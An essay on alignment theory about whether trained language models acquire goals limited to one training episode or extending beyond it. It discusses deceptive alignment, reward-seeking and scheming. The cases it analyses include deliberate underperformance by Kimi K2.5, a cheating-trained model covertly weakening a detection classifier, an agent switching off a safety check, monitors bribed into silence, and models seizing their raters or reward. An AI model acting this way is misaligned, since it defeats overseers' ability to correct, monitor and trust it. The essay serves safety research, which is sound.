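The coin collector trained from scratch could not start out with the goal "coins in this episode", because it had no concept of an episode. A language model already has the concept from pre-training text about machine learning, so training can select such a goal from the first reward. But many other goals are available too, and a model that knows what an episode is can still care about what happens after it ends.

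### Knowing about the deadline and caring only until then

Suppose a firm pays a saleswoman a commission on each quarter's sales. She knows that this quarter ends on Friday, and she doesn't care about sales that close after that. A retired accountant also knows what a quarter is but has no deadline on Friday. One of the saleswoman's colleagues, who has the same deadline, may want the firm to prosper for decades, but he will spend the week closing deals just as she does.

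A model could have the concept of an episode without applying it to itself, or apply it to itself and still care about what happens after the episode ends. It has the concept if it can explain what an episode is. It applies the concept to itself if it can work out, in the middle of a task, which results will count towards its own reward. Its concern stops at the end of the episode if it would take one coin now over five in the next episode, knowing that both offers are real and having no other reason to choose the one coin. The studies of awareness during training mostly provide evidence about whether models apply the concept to themselves, and that evidence is indirect.

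Training tends to teach a model which results count, because knowing this helps it earn reward. Training puts less pressure on the model to care only about those results. In an online discussion of this question, one commenter argued that an agent gets no feedback on how it would behave across episodes, so it is no more likely to develop machinery that responds to episode boundaries than machinery that responds to some arbitrary feature of its input. This argument holds for a coin world without mines, where both coin goals earn the same reward, but it fails wherever a model can give up reward now to gain something in a later episode.

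Models also learn concepts in pre-training that compete with the concept of an episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, a 2026 post about models that value reward for its own sake, points out that people usually write about an AI system in the singular, by its model name. Developers may reinforce this by training a model to keep one consistent character. If such a model begins to pursue reward for itself, it might take "itself" to mean everything that runs on the same weights. The goal "reward for me" is indexical, like "coins in this episode", but whether it stops at the end of the episode depends on what the model takes "me" to be. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, which is some evidence for the narrower reading, where "me" lasts only for the episode.

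A model could also care about something smaller than an episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a model that cares only about the return for its current action, which is the discounted sum of rewards from that point on. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and the model can have 1 point now or 3 points two steps later. Waiting gives a higher total reward for the episode, but taking the point now gives a higher return for the current action, because the 3 points are discounted to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If developers give a single undiscounted reward at the end, as they usually do for language models, the two goals lead to the same behaviour.

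### Wheaton's argument from the order of development

Deceptive alignment is the case where a model has a goal of its own, knows that its developers want something else, and behaves as they wish during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. Carlsmith cites an analysis by Wheaton (2023) that counts goal-directedness as a separate prerequisite for this. Wheaton's other prerequisites are a goal that extends beyond the episode, situational awareness, and an understanding of the goal that developers intend. Wheaton argued that language models will probably acquire these in a safe order, and put the chance of deceptive alignment below 1% for transformative AI built with roughly existing methods. The argument goes as follows:

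1. Pre-training gives a model concepts such as following instructions and acting ethically, but no goals about the outside world.
2. Fine-tuning includes tasks on which a model with the intended goal earns more than a model with a rough stand-in for it.
3. Because the model already has the right concepts, the easiest way for training to gain this extra reward is to make them the model's goal. It has no reason to build and maintain a proxy.
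4. Long-term goals come later, if they come at all, because updates respond only to the current batch of tasks and developers start with short ones.
5. By the time the model could plan to deceive anyone, it already wants what its developers want.

Wheaton points out that the case for deceptive alignment also needs step 2. If the model's own goal never led it to do worse in training, the model would have nothing to hide.

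The model's understanding doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose a model's goal is to follow instructions within ethical limits, but it misunderstands some of the limits. It can't conceal a disagreement it doesn't know about, so it makes its mistakes openly and training updates improve its concept. A model that wanted paperclips could start deceiving its developers immediately with the same flawed understanding, because it would have separate concepts of what it wants and what its developers want.

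In Wheaton's argument, knowledge of the intended goal makes the model safe, whereas knowledge of episodes and training is one of the things a deceptive model needs. A model could understand exactly when its episode ends and have only a vague idea of what its developers want. It is therefore not reassuring in itself that a model understands episodes before its goals form.

### What the replies leave standing

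Commenters on Wheaton's posts raised several objections, one of which was that the developers' actual rewards will not match their intentions. Human raters have biases, some of them predictable, and will sometimes reward a flattering falsehood over an unwelcome truth. If that happens in 5% of tasks, a model that tries to be honest will get less reward in those tasks than one that tries to please the raters. A model that already understands this when its goals form might therefore come to want high ratings from these people, or a large number on a particular computer.

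Wheaton accepted that models that want reward could be dangerous but had excluded them from the argument, because they have no need to pursue reward as a means to something else. Wheaton's 1% therefore does not cover models that want reward in the current episode, which are the most obvious example of models with an episode-indexed goal.

Hubinger doubted that models would care about reward itself. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he observed that "the reward signal" could mean the value of a mathematical function or the contents of certain transistors, and that either is complicated to specify in terms of the world the model deals with. Developers could also change the stored number without changing their instructions, then penalize a model that followed the number. The later o3 checkpoints followed the grader more readily, which counts somewhat against Hubinger's view, though a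 grader's judgement is simpler to care about than a set of transistors.

Another commenter objected that step 3 confuses representing a goal with having it. A model can represent the intended goal perfectly in the part that predicts the world and still not use it in the part that approves plans. Likewise, it can represent when the episode ends and still have goals that extend beyond it. Someone replied on Wheaton's behalf that the tasks in step 2 would connect the two parts, because that would earn more reward. That seems right, but the tasks only rule out goals that do worse on them. A model could pass all the same tasks whether its goal was to follow instructions in this episode or to see instructions followed everywhere.

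Wheaton and one critic also disagreed about what a model learns first. The critic thought that GPT-3 probably already had the relevant facts about gradient descent, so a model might know about training before it understood the intended goal. Wheaton answered that a model could know these facts but would need further training to apply them to its own updates. The evidence from Olmo 3 and o3 fits parts of both views, since some ability to recognize tests was present after pre-training and reasoning about graders grew much later. The model probably also learns the intended goal in pieces. Pre-training text explains what following instructions means, but much less of it explains how a particular company wants its model to weigh an instruction against a possible harm.

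The same critic suggested that a horizon could lengthen suddenly. Some people give little thought to anything a century away until they hear an argument for longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, and then they care about the next 10,000 years. Wheaton considered people a poor guide to gradient descent, because it would lengthen a horizon only if even the smallest step in that direction improved performance on the current batch.

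In Wheaton's account, deception becomes likely only if the model understands the intended goal after it has become goal-directed, after its goals have become long-term, and after it has become aware of training. If each of these had an independent 20% chance, the chance of all three would be 0.8%. But they aren't independent, because a model would be late to understand a difficult goal in all three respects. If the first has a 20% chance and each of the others then has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is about 13%. Wheaton gives a good reason to think it is safer for the model to understand the intended goal before these developments than after them, but not for a figure as low as 1%.

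### How understanding could remove a goal's time limit

Hubinger also starts with a model that understands training before it has an accurate version of the intended goal, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Such a model has learned more about what training rewards than it uses when it acts. Hubinger calls this gap an overhang, and training can increase the model's reward by getting it to use more of what it has learned.

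Training could replace the model's proxies with a pointer to its own understanding of what developers want. Wheaton expects something close to this. Hubinger thinks the pointer is hard to get right, and compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. That is usually its mother, but a duckling raised by people follows a person instead, and keeps doing so even if it later learns which bird is its mother. A model might similarly learn to do whatever a certain person says, or whatever a certain computer records. Either pointer would be wrong in some situations, and each mistake would lower the model's reward until training corrected it.

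The other way is to keep the proxies and remove their time limit. Suppose a model wants to collect coins in the next episode, and training changes this to wanting coins indefinitely. Because the model understands training, it works out that it should for now do what its developers reward, and collect coins once they can no longer change it. Training doesn't have to specify what the developers want, since the model now has its own reason to find out. Whatever it learns about their wishes improves its behaviour immediately. Its goal would then crystallize, meaning that training would stop changing it, because the model would earn the same reward whether it wanted coins, stamps or paperclips.

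Hubinger expects training to take this second route because the change is short and simple and brings a large gain. Many different long-term goals would also work, whereas few goals match the developers' own. But a deceptive model has to use some computation to work out what to do, while a model with the intended goal can just do it.

If this account is right, a model must understand episodes to have a goal limited to the current one, but that understanding can also lead training to remove the limit. The collector starts with a within-episode goal, and training gives it a beyond-episode goal because it knows enough about episodes and updates to pursue such a goal cleverly. The same change wouldn't help a model that didn't know it was in training.

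### Whether small steps could get there

Carlsmith is not convinced that gradient descent could make this change. He describes a science assistant whose developers want honest help, but which is mostly curious about whatever comes up in the current episode. Its curiosity lowers its reward somewhat. Redesigning it as a schemer might recover that reward, but gradient descent responds only to the effects of tiny changes to the weights, not to those of a complete redesign. If a tiny change made the assistant care about what it might discover by tomorrow as well as today, it would still have no reason to scheme unless it could escape modification by then.

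An invented reward curve shows the difficulty. Let $H$ be the assistant's horizon, counted in episodes, and suppose training ends in about 1,000 episodes. The assistant earns 8 points per episode with its present curiosity and would earn 10 by training-gaming, but each extra episode in its horizon distracts it a little, at a cost of $c$ points:

$$R(H) = 8 - c\,(H-1) + \frac{2}{1+e^{-(H-1000)/50}}$$

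If $c = 0.001$, the model would earn about 8.8 points with a horizon of 1,200 episodes, more than the 8 it earns now. But at $H = 1$, each additional episode of horizon raises the last term by less than a ten-billionth of a point. The penalty $c$ is more than ten million times larger, so the updates keep the horizon short.

The outcome depends on what a small change to the weights alters, though. Suppose the assistant instead gives a small weight $w$ to everything it might discover after training. Indulging its curiosity now is worth 1 to it. Training-gaming raises the chance that its curiosity survives by 0.1%, and survival would be worth a million. It then has reason to game its training when

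$$w \times 0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 > 1$$

which means that $w$ only has to exceed 0.1%. Below that point the updates still have no reason to raise it, but chance variation during training would have a much shorter distance to cover.

Carlsmith makes a similar point with the example of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny adjustment to his synapses seems likely to turn him into a longtermist, because his habits and ways of thinking would have to change along with his aims. Some analyses treat a model as having a slot for its goal and a separate engine for achieving it, so that changing the goal immediately redirects the engine. Carlsmith doubts that people work like this, and if models don't either, gradient descent has to change more than the goal.

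He still doesn't rule the change out. Networks have so many adjustable weights that intuitions about which routes exist are unreliable, and people once had similar doubts about whether eyes could evolve. If training could find such a route, it wouldn't need to reach a suitable goal by chance, because it would push the model towards any goal that led it to pursue high reward. Some of these goals aren't sinister. For example, a model that wanted its developers to get raises might pursue high reward if it thought its scores would help them.

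The objection from small steps is weakest for a model that already values reward. As *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* notes, pursuing reward for this episode and pursuing reward for all the model's copies have nearly everything in common. To move from the first goal to the second, the model might only need to change what it counts as itself. But if training can easily widen the goal this way, it can also easily narrow it again.

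A model that already understands training can also develop a long-term goal for reasons other than the reward that scheming would bring. Carlsmith imagines an AI scientist that knows how its training works but doesn't game it, and whose interests keep developing until it wants to understand as much of the universe as it can. It notices only afterward that playing along with training would serve this goal. Slack in training could give the goal time to develop, because the model could keep a less rewarding goal long after it understood how training works.

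### When the model is wrong about its episode

Even if training produces an episode-indexed goal, that goal applies only up to the point where the model believes the episode ends. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that reports on its own work and receives a separate score for the report. The report then belongs to a different episode, even when it immediately follows the work in the same conversation.

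Suppose a model has cheated on a task and earned 10 points. Its developers then ask whether it cheated and give 2 points for an honest answer, without taking away the 10. A model that cares only about the reward for its report should confess. If it wrongly thinks that the task and the report share a reward, and that it will lose the 10 points by confessing, it will lie. The model's goal is limited to the current episode in both cases, but its belief about where the episode begins and ends is different.

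Developers could make the episode's boundary harder to find by revising scores later. One commenter on an AI takeover scenario expected them to do this by default, scoring an hour of work immediately with a best guess, then correcting the score as the results became clear. The incentivized episode could then last for months, and a model that understood this would care how its work looked months later.

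Højmark and colleagues note that models that seek reward can be mistaken about what graders reward, or whether there is a grader at all, and that further training usually reduces such errors. Further training should reduce some errors about episode boundaries more than others. A model that thinks its episode has ended when it hasn't will neglect work that still counts, and so lose reward. A model that thinks the episode is longer than it is loses reward only when it gives up reward in the actual episode for something it expects later. Training can't correct either mistake after developers stop updating the model.

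An agent could easily mistake a continued task for a new one after its context is summarized. For example, an agent repairing software might switch off a slow safety check, intending to switch it back on before it finishes. Its history then grows too long, and a summary replaces it. If the agent takes the summary for the start of a new episode, it may regard the disabled check as part of a job that has already been scored. Training that rewards the whole task, as CompactionRL does, would discourage this mistake, but an agent might still make it with a kind of summary it had never seen.

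Apollo Research accidentally found a related error, in which a model learned about an event but was wrong about whether it had already happened. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up to the work of Højmark and colleagues, describes an attempt to teach the model Kimi K2.5, through invented documents, that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too highly on a benchmark. The researchers wanted to see whether it would deliberately underperform to avoid this. It sometimes did underperform on purpose, but its reasoning showed that it believed the unlearning had already happened and that it was no longer clever enough to do well.

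### When there may be no reward at all

After training, a model that wants reward in the current episode may be in a conversation that has no reward. How it behaves depends partly on whether it can tell. Let $q$ be its estimate of the chance that it is still in training, and $R(a)$ the reward that action $a$ would earn there. Since no action earns anything outside training, the expected reward is

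$$q\,R(a) + (1-q) \times 0 = q\,R(a)$$

If a model wants only reward, its best action is the same for any probability $q$ above zero that it is in training. A model that thinks there is a 1% chance of being in training should therefore act as if it were certain of it. Redwood Research considers this kind of behaviour quite plausible. If the model became certain that there was no reward, every action would be worth zero, so its goal would give it no guidance. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that it might then fall back on other drives, or start to reflect on what it should want, with results that are hard to predict.

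The same calculation can let much stranger possibilities affect a model's behavior. Carlsmith mentions a speculative argument that a model with only short-term goals might suspect it is in a simulation run by AI systems that have already taken power and reward it for helping such a takeover. It could then behave much like a schemer while caring about nothing after its own episode. Redwood Research discusses a broader version, in which a model responds to rewards it expects from whoever holds power in the future.

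Carlsmith gives this argument little weight. It depends on disputed views in decision theory and in anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own place among possible observers. It also requires the model to reach a very specific conclusion about who is running the simulation. If the model thought people were running the simulation to see whether it could be trusted, the same reasoning would favour good behaviour. But the argument does identify a separate source of risk, which shortening a model's horizon won't remove because it comes from where the model thinks it is.

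### Evidence on incentives outside the episode

It is still unclear whether the reward-seeking that researchers have observed stops at the end of the episode. Højmark and colleagues' measure cannot settle this because it does not distinguish models that value a grader's approval for its own sake from those that value it as a means to something later.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (July 2026) suggests that current models probably seek approval without any further aim. It proposes, as an open problem, a test that changes what models believe about the consequences of pleasing a grader. For instance, one copy of a model could learn from invented documents that a grader's scores decide which models the company keeps, and another that the scores have no effect once a task is over. A model whose only goal is reward in the current episode should treat the grader the same way in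 both cases.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* describes one suggestive transcript. Researchers trained a model to cheat for reward, then asked it to write instructions for a classifier that would detect cheating. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without anyone noticing, although nobody was going to use the classifier on that episode. This looks like concern for later episodes, but the training may instead have taught the model a general tendency to undermine anything that catches cheats, without any plan to benefit from doing so.

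Training in which episodes interact would give models more reason to care only about their own episode. If several copies of a model work on the same code and each earns reward for its own part, a copy that neglects its part to help another loses reward. The post says such interactions are largely absent from current training but likely to become common. For near-future models that value reward for its own sake, it estimates a 55% chance that they will care only about the current episode, a 25% chance that they will care about later episodes and protect that goal during training, and a 20% chance that they will care about later episodes but not protect the goal. These are one researcher's tentative estimates, and they suggest that the question is far from settled even for models that know a lot about training.

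### Seizing the reward before the episode ends

A within-episode goal would not make a model safe, even if the model knew exactly which episode it was in. A reader of Carlsmith's work argued that a model basically doesn't need goals extending beyond the episode to be dangerous. Suppose developers train a model in simulations, and real people rate its behaviour. In one simulation, the model could seize its simulated raters and force them to give it a thumbs-up. It behaves well because it understands that the real raters would see this and mark it down, and training reinforces that reasoning. When the model later has a chance to seize the real raters outside the simulation, the same reasoning favours doing so.

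This model never plans past the end of an episode and doesn't need to deceive anyone during training. It is dangerous because it represents its situation accurately enough to distinguish the simulated raters from the real ones.

Carlsmith agreed that such a model would have an incentive to take control of its reward, and might fake good behaviour to get the chance. He still considered it much less frightening than a schemer, especially if episodes are short, because it may not have time to take control of anything. It also has little reason to weaken safety work now for the benefit of some future model. It may also reveal its goals if developers honestly offer it control of its own reward in an isolated system, because it doesn't care about deployment and so wouldn't refuse in order to protect it. It might still refuse if it didn't believe the offer, and Redwood Research warns that training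 against such tests could teach it to distrust such offers.

A copy of the same model could also serve as a monitor. If the monitor cares only about the reward for its own report, it gains nothing by covering for the copy it is watching. This advantage disappears if the watched copy can hide its actions well enough that the monitor expects no reward for reporting them, or can convincingly promise the monitor a larger reward for staying silent.

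How much damage the model can do depends on how long it thinks its episode is. A model that expects its reward after building a single piece of software has little opportunity to take over anything, while one that treats its entire deployment as a single episode could have months. Redwood Research therefore suggests giving such models small, separate assignments, although this makes them work together less well. The protection weakens as models become more capable, because a faster and more powerful system needs less time to take control of its reward, and may get it more reliably that way than by leaving the decision to people.
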